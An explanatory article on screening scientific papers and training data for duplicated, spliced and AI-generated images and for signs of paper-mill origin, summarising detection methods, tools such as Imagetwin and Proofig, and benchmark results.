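*Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) describes a complete method for finding copied images across papers. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may use the same picture in papers for unrelated customers.

The program first extracts the figures from each PDF, a step that can miss many of them. An earlier system, described in *SILA* (Moreira, Cardenuto and colleagues, 2022), recovered only 71% of 1,876 figures. The program then splits each figure into panels, the separate pictures within it. Cardenuto and colleagues trained an object detector on 3,836 figures to find panels and label their type. Splitting also removes letters and diagrams, which look alike in many papers and would cause false matches.

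Next, the program uses a method called SIFT to extract local features, which are points with a distinctive pattern around them, such as the edge of an oddly shaped cell. SIFT describes each point with a list of numbers that stays about the same when someone enlarges, rotates or recolours the picture. The program then pairs each point in one panel with the most similar point in the other.

Many of these pairs are wrong, so the program looks for a set of pairs that fit a single movement of the whole picture. If a copy has been scaled by s, rotated by an angle θ and shifted by a and b, a point at (x, y) moves to:

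x′ = s(x cos θ − y sin θ) + a

y′ = s(x sin θ + y cos θ) + b

Each pair of points supplies two equations, so two pairs are enough to solve for the four unknowns. The program solves the equations for a few randomly chosen pairs and counts how many of the other pairs agree with the solution. It repeats this many times and keeps the solution that the most pairs agree with. Cardenuto and colleagues use a refined version that also allows for tilting, and they discard any two panels with fewer than 20 consistent pairs. SIFT descriptions change when a picture is flipped, so the program repeats the test with a mirror image.

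This check is strict because wrong pairs are rarely consistent with each other. In a 500-by-500-pixel panel, a random point has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of landing within three pixels of the predicted position. Twenty such chance matches are very unlikely unless the picture contains a repeating pattern.

Finally, the program outlines the shared region with the smallest convex shape that contains the matched points. It reports the match if this region covers at least 1% of either panel. If one panel is a crop showing half of another, the shared region covers 100% of the crop and 50% of the other panel.

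The same approach can find copy-move edits, in which someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in that picture. The program compares the picture with itself and ignores each point's match with itself. Marking the copied area precisely is difficult. On 180 figures from retracted papers, Moreira and colleagues' copy-move detector had an average F1 score of 0.35, where 1 means that the marked pixels are exactly right. The low score was partly due to loosely drawn reference boxes. In one figure, the detector found every copied band but scored only 0.48.

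Image matching works only if the copy still contains some of the original pixels. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026) lists four kinds of reuse: a whole figure, part of a figure, the underlying data, and the conceptual structure. If someone redraws a stolen bar chart as a line graph, there may be no matching points to find. Matching can also wrongly flag honest graphs, because plots of different data often look alike. Cardenuto and colleagues therefore left graphs out of their experiments and recommend checking the numbers instead.

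### Splices

A splice combines pieces of different pictures. The source of an added piece may not be in the collection, so a splice detector looks for differences within the picture.

Every camera or scanner adds a fine grain, called noise, to its pictures, and uneven noise can be evidence of editing. A program can isolate the noise by subtracting a smoothed copy of the picture and then measure its strength in small squares. If one rectangle has half as much noise as the background around it, someone may have pasted it in. In blots, a sudden jump in background brightness between two lanes can also show where someone joined them. Moreira and colleagues describe an earlier screen by Bucci that combined this test with a search for duplicates and found manipulation in 5.7% of 1,364 papers.

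Compression can also leave evidence of editing. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each block. A piece cut from one JPEG and pasted into another keeps traces of its old blocks. These traces usually don't line up with the new picture's blocks, and the piece's detail may have been rounded more coarsely or more finely than the rest of the picture.

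Shrinking a figure or saving it again can weaken or erase both signals, and authors, publishers and web crawlers often do one or both. Differences in noise can also have a harmless cause, since a figure may combine pictures from two microscopes. It is therefore better to test each panel separately. Even a definite splice may not be a problem, because researchers often cut out irrelevant lanes to put the relevant ones side by side. Bik and colleagues did not count such cuts, though some journals require authors to disclose them.

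### Searching 100 million images

A collection of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 images, which a computer can compare, and about 5 × 10^15 pairs for 100 million images. At a million comparisons a second, which is much faster than SIFT matching, checking all the pairs in the larger collection would take about 160 years.

Earlier researchers avoided the problem by comparing fewer papers with each other. Moreira and colleagues write that Acuna, Brookes and Kording searched about 2.6 million images from 760,036 articles, but compared images only between papers with the same first and last authors. This method can reveal a laboratory reusing its own images, but not a paper mill selling one image to several customers.

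A better solution is to give each panel a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises the whole picture. Cardenuto and colleagues produce descriptors with MobileNetV3, a small image-recognition network. For each panel, their program retrieves the 400 panels of the same type with the most similar descriptors and runs the detailed comparison on at most 300 of them. With 100 million panels, that is up to 3 × 10^10 detailed comparisons, or about one for every 170,000 possible pairs.

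Comparing every pair among 100 million descriptors would still take 5 × 10^15 comparisons, though each would be much faster. An index avoids most of them by grouping similar descriptors in advance. If it sorts the descriptors into 10,000 groups of 10,000, the program can find a panel's closest matches by comparing its descriptor with the 10,000 group averages and then with the contents of the ten nearest groups. That takes 110,000 comparisons per panel instead of 100 million. Cardenuto and colleagues tested their method on at most 47,540 panels and didn't need an index, but for millions of images they recommend a vector database, which provides one.

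The index makes the search practical, but it misses some copies. A single copied band may hardly change the descriptor of a large panel, so the program might never retrieve the band's source panel. False matches also accumulate. If one detailed comparison in a million gives a false match, 3 × 10^10 comparisons produce 30,000 of them. *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse* (2020) measures how often features match across a large set of published figures, so that a program can rank matches by confidence and discard trivial ones automatically.

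### Imagetwin and Proofig in use

Journals now pay for programs such as Imagetwin and Proofig, which look for duplicated images within a manuscript and can also compare its images with published ones.

The American Society for Microbiology tried Imagetwin on all 15 of its journals from March 2023 to March 2024. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts. When Imagetwin flagged a duplication, an image specialist inspected it, then subtracted one picture from the other in Photoshop, which gives solid black if they are identical. A duplication counted only if all three checks confirmed it.

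The staff confirmed duplications in 248 manuscripts. Separate checks found undisclosed splicing in 125 and uneven enhancement, such as brightening only part of a picture, in 37. Authors resolved most of these 410 cases by replacing a picture or explaining the reuse. Twelve cases went to the editors, who revoked six acceptances. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a concern before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't say how many of Imagetwin's flags the specialist rejected, so we can't tell from the pilot how often a flag is right before anyone reviews it.

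They conclude that duplication has not increased since Bik's survey, because the 248 manuscripts they counted are 3.9% of the 6,416 the journals accepted. But they screened only 2,627 of those, and 248 is 9.4% of that number. The 9.4% figure is the fairer comparison because every paper in Bik's survey mentioned western blots. It still doesn't prove an increase, because software finds copies that people miss and the journals counted some undisclosed reuse that Bik's team would have accepted.

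The American Association for Cancer Research used Proofig at nine journals from January 2021 to May 2022. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that editors uploaded 1,367 manuscripts, reviewed the program's findings and sent authors questions about 207 of them. Twelve of the 207 turned out not to involve duplication, so the editors and the program together had a precision of 94%. In a small comparison on 27 manuscripts, editors found 5 duplications by eye, taking 8 minutes per manuscript, and 11 with Proofig, taking 4.4 minutes.

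In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, a manual search missed 41 of the 115 papers with duplications, and only the Imagetwin software found them. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson point out in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication* that the same person did the manual search and reviewed the software's flags, which could have biased the result.

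The highest rate comes from *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025), which covers a single field, brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The researchers had planned to review treatments. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, but none had worked in patients. The researchers became suspicious and checked the images instead. They inspected blots from 80 random articles by eye, ran all 608 articles through Imagetwin's software several times, and had the company compare the articles with each other.

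Researchers marked 250 articles as suspicious and cleared seven after further checks, leaving 243, or 40% of the articles examined. Of these, 239 had problems with images, and 133 shared an image with another article. The researchers investigated this field because its results looked implausible, so it is not typical. But 40% is probably an underestimate for the field, because the software Imagetwin missed some duplications that people saw and can give different results for a whole PDF and for a single high-resolution image from it.

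| Study | Papers checked | Papers with confirmed image problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bik and colleagues, by eye | 20,621 | 782 | 3.8% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, Imagetwin, duplications only | 2,627 | 248 | 9.4% |
| Evanko, Proofig | 1,367 | 195 | 14% |
| *Toxicology Reports* study, by eye and Imagetwin | 715 | 115 | 16% |
| Aquarius and colleagues, by eye and Imagetwin | 608 | 239 | 39% |

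By the end of July 2025, journals had retracted only 19 of the 243 problematic haemorrhage articles. A developer who removed only retracted papers would have kept 92% of the problematic articles.

### A harder test for detectors

None of these studies gives the sensitivity or specificity of the software alone. Measuring those requires images whose edits are already known. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) provides them in a benchmark of 581,865 biomedical images, made up of 30,536 unaltered images, a test set of 17,269 images from papers with documented problems, and 534,060 artificial forgeries. Nandi and Natarajan made a third of the forgeries with ordinary editing operations such as copying and rotating, a third with image generators, and a third with a generator guided by written instructions, such as one to duplicate a particular band.

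They trained a detector called Integscan and compared it with older methods on the real test set. They scored each by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. These are the results for duplication between images:

| Method | Is the image affected? | Which pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT matching | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| TruFor, a general forgery detector | 0.409 | 0.317 |
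| MONet, built for biomedical duplication | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| Integscan | 0.776 | 0.604 |

SIFT did badly because biomedical images contain many repeated structures. Dark bands look much alike, so a point in one blot can match many points in another. Integscan did better on every type of image, though its creators also built the benchmark. Their paper reports an F1 score of 97.4% in another test on what appears to be the same set. That is hard to reconcile with a pixel score of 0.604, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

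Even a score of 0.776 is too low for automatic deletion. If half of the test images were affected and the detector made both kinds of error equally often, that score would mean 89% sensitivity and 89% specificity. If 1% of the panels in a training set contained improper copies, the detector would flag about 12% of all panels, and only about 7% of the flagged panels would actually contain them.

### Legitimate reuse and human review

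Even a correct match doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The most common innocent case is a loading control. Researchers who run a western blot also measure a protein such as beta-actin, which should be equally abundant in every sample, to check that they put the same amount of material in each lane. They can test one set of samples for several proteins, so the same beta-actin bands can legitimately appear in several figures. Reusing the bands for a different experiment is improper because they contain no information about that experiment's samples. The pixels are identical in both cases, so reviewers can tell them apart only by reading the captions and methods.

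Counting shared controls as duplication can change the measured rate considerably. Bik and colleagues discuss a study by Oksvold that found duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. Many of the duplicates showed the same experiment. When Bik's team screened 427 papers from the same journals and did not count such reuse, they found duplication in 6.8%.

Microscopy figures can repeat content for legitimate reasons. For example, a figure may show red and green stains in separate panels and then overlay them in a third. Moreira and colleagues' system flagged panels like these. It also flagged blots that happened to be symmetrical, because one half matched a mirror image of the other. In Evanko's study, 28% of the queries concerned duplications that authors had made deliberately for presentation.

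Journals therefore have a person check every flag. In Gerhard's *Detection or Deception*, Proofig's founder says the program "is not the judge". Sometimes even an expert can't decide from the published figure. The Scientist's *40 percent of stroke animal studies may have problematic images* reports that some researchers whose haemorrhage studies looked suspicious sent their raw images, which helped to clear their papers. A developer screening a training set can rarely ask for raw images.

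A developer doesn't have to decide whether anyone cheated. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, by Bik, Fang and colleagues, followed up 59 problematic papers in one journal, which led to 41 corrections, 5 retractions and 13 cases with no action, and concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes. A model trained on a picture with the wrong caption learns the same false association whether the author was careless or dishonest. A developer who wrongly excludes a sound picture loses a little data, whereas a journal that makes the same mistake can damage someone's career.

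A program can therefore do much of the work without review. It can extract figures, split them into panels, build the index, match the candidates and record the shared regions. It can also delete extra copies when both the picture and the caption are the same, since that is ordinary deduplication. Unreviewed flags can also be useful in bulk. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) used flags from another program, FigCheck, as indicators of possible duplication across a whole field, without treating them as proof of misconduct.

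Matches with conflicting captions need more care. If one picture appears as liver cells in one paper and lung cells in another, at least one caption is wrong, but the match doesn't show which. A developer could leave out both pictures automatically if the collection has plenty of similar ones. Before deleting a whole paper or a picture of something rare, it's worth having a person read the captions and methods. At Evanko's 4.4 minutes per manuscript, checking a million papers would take about 73,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working for a year, so reviewers would have to focus on the strongest matches.

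## Telling generated images from real ones

Image matching finds a reused picture because the copy and the original share pixels. A generated picture has no earlier photograph to match. Image generators usually start from random noise, so even two pictures made from the same instruction differ in their fine detail. Bik (2026), in *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*, adds that these pictures lack the usual traces of hand editing, such as repeated blocks of pixels and inconsistent JPEG compression. Matching can still catch a generated blot that a paper mill sells to several customers, but not one that appears only once. To detect that one, a screener has to look for traces left by the generator.

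### Upsampling patterns

Many generators build a small picture and enlarge it in steps. One way to double a row of pixels is to put a zero after every value and then smooth the result. A plain grey row of 10, 10, 10 becomes 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. Ideally, the smoothing fills each gap by adding half of the value on the left to half of the value on the right, which gives 10 again. If the network has learned to use 45% instead of half, each gap gets 9, and the row alternates between 10 and 9. Nobody would notice the difference by eye, but it repeats every two pixels across the whole picture, so it shows up as a sharp peak in a Fourier transform, which separates a picture into patterns that repeat at different intervals.

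*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) tested this explanation on three versions of StyleGAN, an early image generator, and found that smoother enlarging methods left weaker traces. Diffusion models turn noise into a picture step by step. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) found no such traces in pictures from diffusion models that work directly on pixels. The traces do appear in pictures from systems like Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end with a network called an autoencoder.

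Ordinary processing easily damages this signal. Shrinking the example row to half its size averages each 10 with the 9 beside it, and the pattern disappears. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail and adds a pattern of its own. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) reports that strong compression can completely hide the traces of Stable Diffusion. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), however, a related sign, excess energy at the highest frequencies, was still visible at JPEG quality 60. But that test used real pictures passed through one autoencoder and then compressed, without resizing, so it is probably close to a best case.

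### Missing camera noise

A real photograph carries a trace of the camera's sensor, because no two pixels respond to light in exactly the same way. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 where its neighbours record 100, in every photograph the camera takes. To measure this pattern, an analyst isolates the noise in each photograph, as in a test for splices, and averages the results. Averaging 50 photographs reduces the random noise by a factor of √50, or about seven, while the fixed pattern remains. The analyst then correlates this fingerprint, K, with the noise, R, in the picture in question:

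correlation = Σ (R − R̄)(K − K̄) / √(Σ (R − R̄)² × Σ (K − K̄)²)

Here R̄ and K̄ are averages over all pixels. A correlation clearly above zero suggests that the picture came from that camera.

The method is more suitable for a police laboratory that has the camera than for someone screening photographs from the web. *PRNU-Bench* (2025) reports that the comparison typically needs more than 50 reference photographs from the same camera and is sensitive to resizing. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes an alternative that doesn't depend on a particular camera. Its program learns the general traces of photography from photographs and their metadata, then flags any picture that fits them poorly.

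Missing sensor noise doesn't prove that a scene is invented. If someone uses an AI tool to erase one object from a photograph, the tool may pass the whole picture through its autoencoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that this destroys the match with the camera's sensor noise across the whole picture, and that pasting the original pixels back around the edit restores the match exactly in those areas. A real photograph with a small edit can therefore look entirely generated or almost entirely untouched, depending on whether the editing software pastes the original pixels back.

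### Reconstruction error

A generator's autoencoder can also serve as a test. If it compresses and re-expands a picture that a similar system made, the result should be close to the original, because the picture is already of a kind the autoencoder can produce. A real photograph should change more. With E for the compressing half, D for the expanding half and d for a measure of visual difference, the score for a picture x is:

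reconstruction error = d(x, D(E(x)))

A low error suggests that a picture was generated. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested this signal on 800 real pictures and 700 from seven generators. Their best version had an AUC of 0.825, which fell to 0.794 with JPEG compression at quality 70 and 0.776 at quality 50.

Resizing had larger and less predictable effects. Using pictures at their original resolution instead of resizing them all to 512 pixels raised the AUC for Midjourney pictures from 0.834 to 0.989, but lowered it for pictures from BigGAN, an older generator, from 0.911 to 0.528. A developer who shrinks pictures to save space could therefore change which generators' pictures the detector can detect.

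Zhou and Wang also found that differences in file format can distort tests of a detector. The real pictures in their benchmark had been JPEG files, while the generated ones were in PNG, a format that loses no detail. In one version of the test, compression seemed to improve detection, raising the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. Converting both groups to the same format before compressing them halved the apparent gain, and most of the remaining gain came from BigGAN images.

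Other reconstruction methods run a whole diffusion model on each picture. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that this is slow and that results depend on the model chosen, which may not resemble the one that made the picture.

### General image features

The most robust detectors start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of pictures to describe any picture as a list of numbers. Developers usually leave this network unchanged and train only a small classifier on the numbers. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained such classifiers on pictures from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on pictures from ten generators. The average AUC was 0.849 with OpenCLIP, an older foundation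 model, and 0.988 with the largest version of DINOv3. JPEG compression down to quality 55 barely affected the DINOv3 detector, but strong blur and noise made it miss more generated pictures.

The researchers tested what the detector responds to by running a diffusion model partway backwards on a real photograph, which turned it into partial noise, and then forwards to regenerate the image. The further back they ran the model, the more the detector's score moved towards "generated", even while the scene stayed the same. They then swapped frequency bands between versions and traced the evidence mainly to low and middle frequencies. Patterns at these frequencies are broader than the pixel-level traces of upsampling, so compression and resizing damage them less.

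Some foundation models may also have learned to distinguish generated images from real ones through captions. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that web captions sometimes label images as AI-generated. Captions can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 learned from images alone.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, compared all of these approaches except camera noise on a dataset of 1.43 million images, with pictures from 42 generators. They processed test pictures with random chains of changes such as compression, blur, noise and geometric distortion. These are the AUCs on their standard test set:

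| Detector | Signal | Retrained, clean pictures | Retrained, processed pictures | Not retrained, processed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | Frequency patterns | 0.758 | 0.590 | 0.515 |
| SPAI | Frequency patterns | 0.937 | 0.688 | 0.571 |
| DIRE | Reconstruction error | 0.973 | 0.779 | 0.414 |
| DRCT | Learned from reconstructed pictures | 0.949 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| UFD | General features | 0.928 | 0.863 | 0.476 |

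Detectors that used general features lost the least performance when pictures were processed, but only after the researchers had retrained them on their own data. Downloaded detectors performed close to chance on processed pictures, whichever signal they used. Processing also tended to make detectors flag more real photographs as generated, which is a serious problem for a web crawl because websites resize and recompress many pictures.

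Real-world sharing and recapture also make generated images harder to detect. In tests reported in *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), a DINOv3 classifier caught 93% of generated pictures in their original form, 71% after they had been sent through a social app, and 65% after they had been recaptured, for example by photographing a screen. It still recognised at least 95% of real photographs in all three conditions, so the main effect was that it missed more generated pictures.

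### A benchmark of circulating photographs

Most image training data are everyday photographs, and detectors' accuracy on these varies greatly with the test. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a detector that uses a frozen foundation model and only 10,000 training pictures. It reports that the detector correctly identified 98.3% of recent real photographs and 94.2% of pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The generated pictures in that test came straight from the generators.

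For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pictures that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims about public events. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and people checked the evidence for each label. The benchmark has 600 generated or AI-edited pictures and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The researchers scored 24 detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on the generated or edited pictures and its accuracy on the real ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

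The ten purely visual detectors averaged 58.0%. One of them, PE-518, is built on a foundation model and averaged 95.0% on eight other benchmarks, but it reached only 60.6% here because it detected 23% of the generated pictures. The near-perfect AUCs in Cozzolino and colleagues' tests therefore seem a poor guide to performance on the hardest pictures on the web. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since the visual detectors' AUCs also fell by 7 to 45 percentage points.

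General-purpose chatbots that accept images did better, averaging 73.1%. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60.0% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. At those rates, about 81% of the images it flagged would be generated if 10% of the collection were generated, and about 28% if 1% were.

Part of the chatbots' advantage comes from knowledge of the world. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign survived the wildfire. Some of the advantage also comes from text around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 posts to just the picture, the chatbots' average sensitivity fell by 12.8 percentage points. It fell by 44.8 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and text describing the claim. A screener who uses a chatbot should therefore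 run it before the pipeline separates pictures from their pages.

The detectors usually missed small edits. The benchmark has 20 edited pictures paired with their originals, and in 17 pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the 24 detectors told the two versions apart.

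Generated images in an ordinary crawl are probably easier to detect, because these fakes were realistic enough to circulate and the researchers left out obviously stylised artwork. But some of the models may have seen the pictures, or articles debunking them, during training.

### Forged blots and tumour photographs

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether a current generator could convincingly reverse a published finding. They took 52 authentic images from 16 studies, some of western blots and others of tumours grown under the skin of animals. In April 2026 they uploaded each image to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and asked in plain language for changes, such as reversing the trend in a protein while keeping the background. They made five to ten attempts on average, discarded the failures, and kept one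 altered version of each image without retouching it.

Twenty-four researchers with PhD-level training and more than five years' experience then judged the images. All were active peer reviewers, and none received training for the task. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. They flagged the same share of forged and authentic images, 38.5%, so a flagged image was no more likely to be forged than an unflagged one.

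Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on the same 104 images. AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790, Is It AI had 0.733, and Illuminarty had 0.485, which is no better than guessing. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. If AI or Not scored pairs of one authentic image and one forgery, it would rate the authentic image as more suspicious in about one pair out of five. The researchers found no threshold that they would recommend for routine use.

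The study tested detectors designed for general images, so a detector trained on blots might do better. The images cover only two types and come from a small number of papers. The researchers kept only successful forgeries, so the results don't show how often the generator succeeds. This matters less for screening, because a fraudster would also discard the failures.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had tested two of the same detectors on easier forgeries. He had ChatGPT invent 48 blots in May 2024, using the older DALL-E 3 generator, and compared them with 48 blots from papers published in 2015:

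| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 95.8% | 54.2% | 0.903 |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 0.545 |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 0.510 |

The detector Is It AI may have had a lower AUC in the later study because the generator was better, because the generated images were made from authentic ones, or because the detector itself had changed. Even with its higher score, it is of little practical use. If one in ten blots were generated, only 19% of the blots it flagged would actually be generated. If one in 200 were, the figure would be about 1%.

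Cropping also changed the error rates. When Gosselin cut the blots from four lanes to two, Is It AI's sensitivity fell to 58.3% and its specificity rose to 91.7%, while its AUC stayed almost the same. A screener who applied the false-positive rate from wide blots to narrow ones would badly misestimate what share of them were generated, even without trying to judge single images.

### Detectors trained on scientific figures

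Training detectors on the right kind of image helps, but the benefit is easily lost. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 72,965 real figures from papers and 150,807 synthetic counterparts made with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, including illustrations, overview diagrams and experimental figures. Nine existing detectors caught between 0.2% and 15.3% of the synthetic figures, because they classified nearly every figure as real.

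Retraining fixed this only for generators in the training data. After training on real figures and figures from Nano Banana Pro, a detector called Effort caught 97.6% of that generator's figures but only 28.4% of GPT-image-1.5's. When trained on GPT-image-1.5's figures, the nine detectors caught an average of 87.5% of that generator's figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana Pro's. Training on figures from both generators raised Effort's average accuracy across real figures and the two generators' figures to 95.6%.

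Hu and colleagues then compressed the test images. At JPEG quality 95, which is very light compression, Effort's accuracy fell to 71.6%, and at quality 30 it was still 71.0%. Since the amount of compression made so little difference, the detector may have relied on a cue that any JPEG compression destroys. The training images were all PNGs, so adding JPEG copies to the training set is an obvious thing to try.

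*GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test for western blots. Its generator takes an outline of the bands and a real blot as a style guide, so a user can choose the result the blot shows and the background's appearance separately. Effort, the best of six general detectors, caught 18.9% of 360 generated blots that people had checked for plausibility. It flagged real blots more often, at rates of 28.5% to 34.4%.

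Detectors designed for blots did no better. Shao and colleagues ran 120 configurations of one such method, and the median balanced accuracy was 49.5%. Another detector separated real from fake blots in its own test set but scored GAN-Blot's output similarly to real blots. Proofig and Imagetwin reported no AI-generated images in a set of examples that was too small to establish a detection rate.

Three experts failed to identify 81.3% of 75 GAN-Blot images as synthetic. Yet when asked to mark implausible features, they marked at least one band or background in 44% of the images. The reported results include no real blots for comparison, so experts may find some of the same faults in genuine blots.

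### What people can still see

Bik found most of the duplications in the 2016 survey by eye, but in her 2026 article she writes that people are not good at spotting generated images, and that experts tend to rate generated microscopy images as more likely to be real than genuine ones. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), she says that she still scans papers by eye alongside Imagetwin and Proofig, but that both programs have trouble with AI images and can wrongly flag low-contrast pictures from older papers. By the time a figure is published, compression has removed much of the fine detail that could help identify it as generated.

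People sometimes do better than this. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) found that professional investigators with law enforcement experience beat all six tools in the study on faces and edited photographs. The investigators were judging familiar subjects, whereas Luo's reviewers had no forensic training.

Reviewers may also catch more generated images if they check specific biological details instead of asking themselves whether a picture looks fake. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists one generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that removes pigment from patches of skin, alongside three real ones. All three leading specialists took the generated picture for real. Once told the answer, all three pointed out that the hair in the pale patches had kept its colour,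 which is unusual in the real disease. This evidence comes from a single generated picture, so it can't support a general rule.

### Raw files and what to use without them

Luo and colleagues propose that journals require original, uncropped images at submission, such as the full membrane of a blot. Staff would then check the metadata and ask about files where it is missing, and reviewers would look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight. Bik also recommends asking for raw images when a lot depends on a paper, because current generators can't easily produce large, high-quality raw files. Generators may improve, however, and a raw file is strong evidence only if someone compares it with the published figure and the experiment's records.

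A curator assembling a training set usually gets only the published figure. If the journal or a data repository hosts uncropped blots or original microscope files, the crawler should collect them with the paper. Missing metadata means much less for a web picture than for a journal submission, since websites often remove it. Signed origin records and watermarks are useful when they survive.

When no raw file exists, the date is the best substitute. A blot that an archive captured in 2015 did not come from ChatGPT, although someone may have altered it by hand. For newer papers, Bik suggests looking for retraction notices, finding out whether an independent laboratory has reproduced the result, and checking PubPeer, a site where scientists post concerns about published work. If PubPeer lists no concerns about a paper, that may only mean nobody has examined it. Replication is the most valuable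 check because it tests the finding itself, but many papers have not been replicated.

Detector scores are most useful for choosing which of the remaining images a person should examine. The screener should score the file as downloaded, before the pipeline resizes it, and measure false alarms on old images of the same type, format and crop. A curator could still keep a correctly flagged diagram of a cell, on the same terms as any other illustration, if it is accurate and properly disclosed as generated. There is much less reason to keep a recent blot with a high score, no raw file and no replication.

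## Screening scientific papers for paper-mill origin

Image checks miss some fabricated papers, either because the papers contain no photographs or because the checks can't distinguish generated photographs from real ones. If such a paper came from a paper mill, its wording, reagents and publication history may still reveal its origin, because mills produce papers in bulk and reuse material.

### How a paper mill works

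A paper mill sells authorship to researchers who want more publications to advance their careers. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, report that the first and last places in the author list cost the most, and that the price rises once a journal has accepted the manuscript.

Mills keep costs down by writing from templates. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* that these templates probably consist of ready-made sentences in which only the specialist terms change. For example, a mill could sell "Silencing gene A slows the growth of liver cancer cells" to one customer and the same sentence about gene B and lung cancer to another. Mills often cite their own earlier papers, and they may send one manuscript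 to several journals at once or bribe an editor to accept it.

Mass production also causes mistakes. Park, West and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* that paper-mill writers may not fully understand the experiments they describe, or may not have time to check them.

### Tortured phrases

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) reported papers that replaced standard technical terms with strange synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest" and "mean square blunder" for "mean square error". *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) attributes such phrases to paraphrasing software that authors use to get copied text past plagiarism checks, not to people writing in a second language. The software swaps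 words one at a time, even when two or three of them form a fixed term.

When Cabanac and colleagues searched an academic database for 30 of these phrases, the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 108 days in early 2020 to 25 days in early 2021, so its reviewing had probably failed.

A program called the Problematic Paper Screener now searches the scientific literature for known tortured phrases. A person checks each hit, because articles about tortured phrases also contain them and a phrase like "enormous information" can appear in legitimate papers. Someone screening a training set can run the same search on converted text with very little computation and require several different phrases before acting.

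A search for garbled technical terms finds only papers that went through crude paraphrasing software. A chatbot rewording a paragraph will normally keep the term "artificial intelligence". Searching for words typical of chatbots is no substitute. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found at least one of 12 such words in the titles or abstracts of 15.8% of retracted papers from 2024, against 8.1% of other papers. The sample had 262 retracted papers and 245,741 others, so a filter based on these words would remove about 480 unretracted papers for every retracted one.

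### Wrong sequences and cell lines

Researchers often study what a gene does by silencing it with a short strand of RNA. They compare the effect with that of a control strand, which should match no human gene. Their paper prints both strands as strings of letters, and nobody can tell by eye which gene a string matches.

Byrne and Labbé checked the nucleotide sequences in 48 very similar gene studies by hand. According to *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, 38 of the studies (79%) misidentified at least one sequence. Such errors can make a result impossible, for example when a study uses the same sequence both to silence a gene and as the control, yet reports different effects.

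The researchers then built a program, Seek & Blastn, to do most of the work:

1. It extracts each sequence from the paper, along with the authors' description of it.
2. It runs the sequence through Blastn, a search program that finds matching genes.
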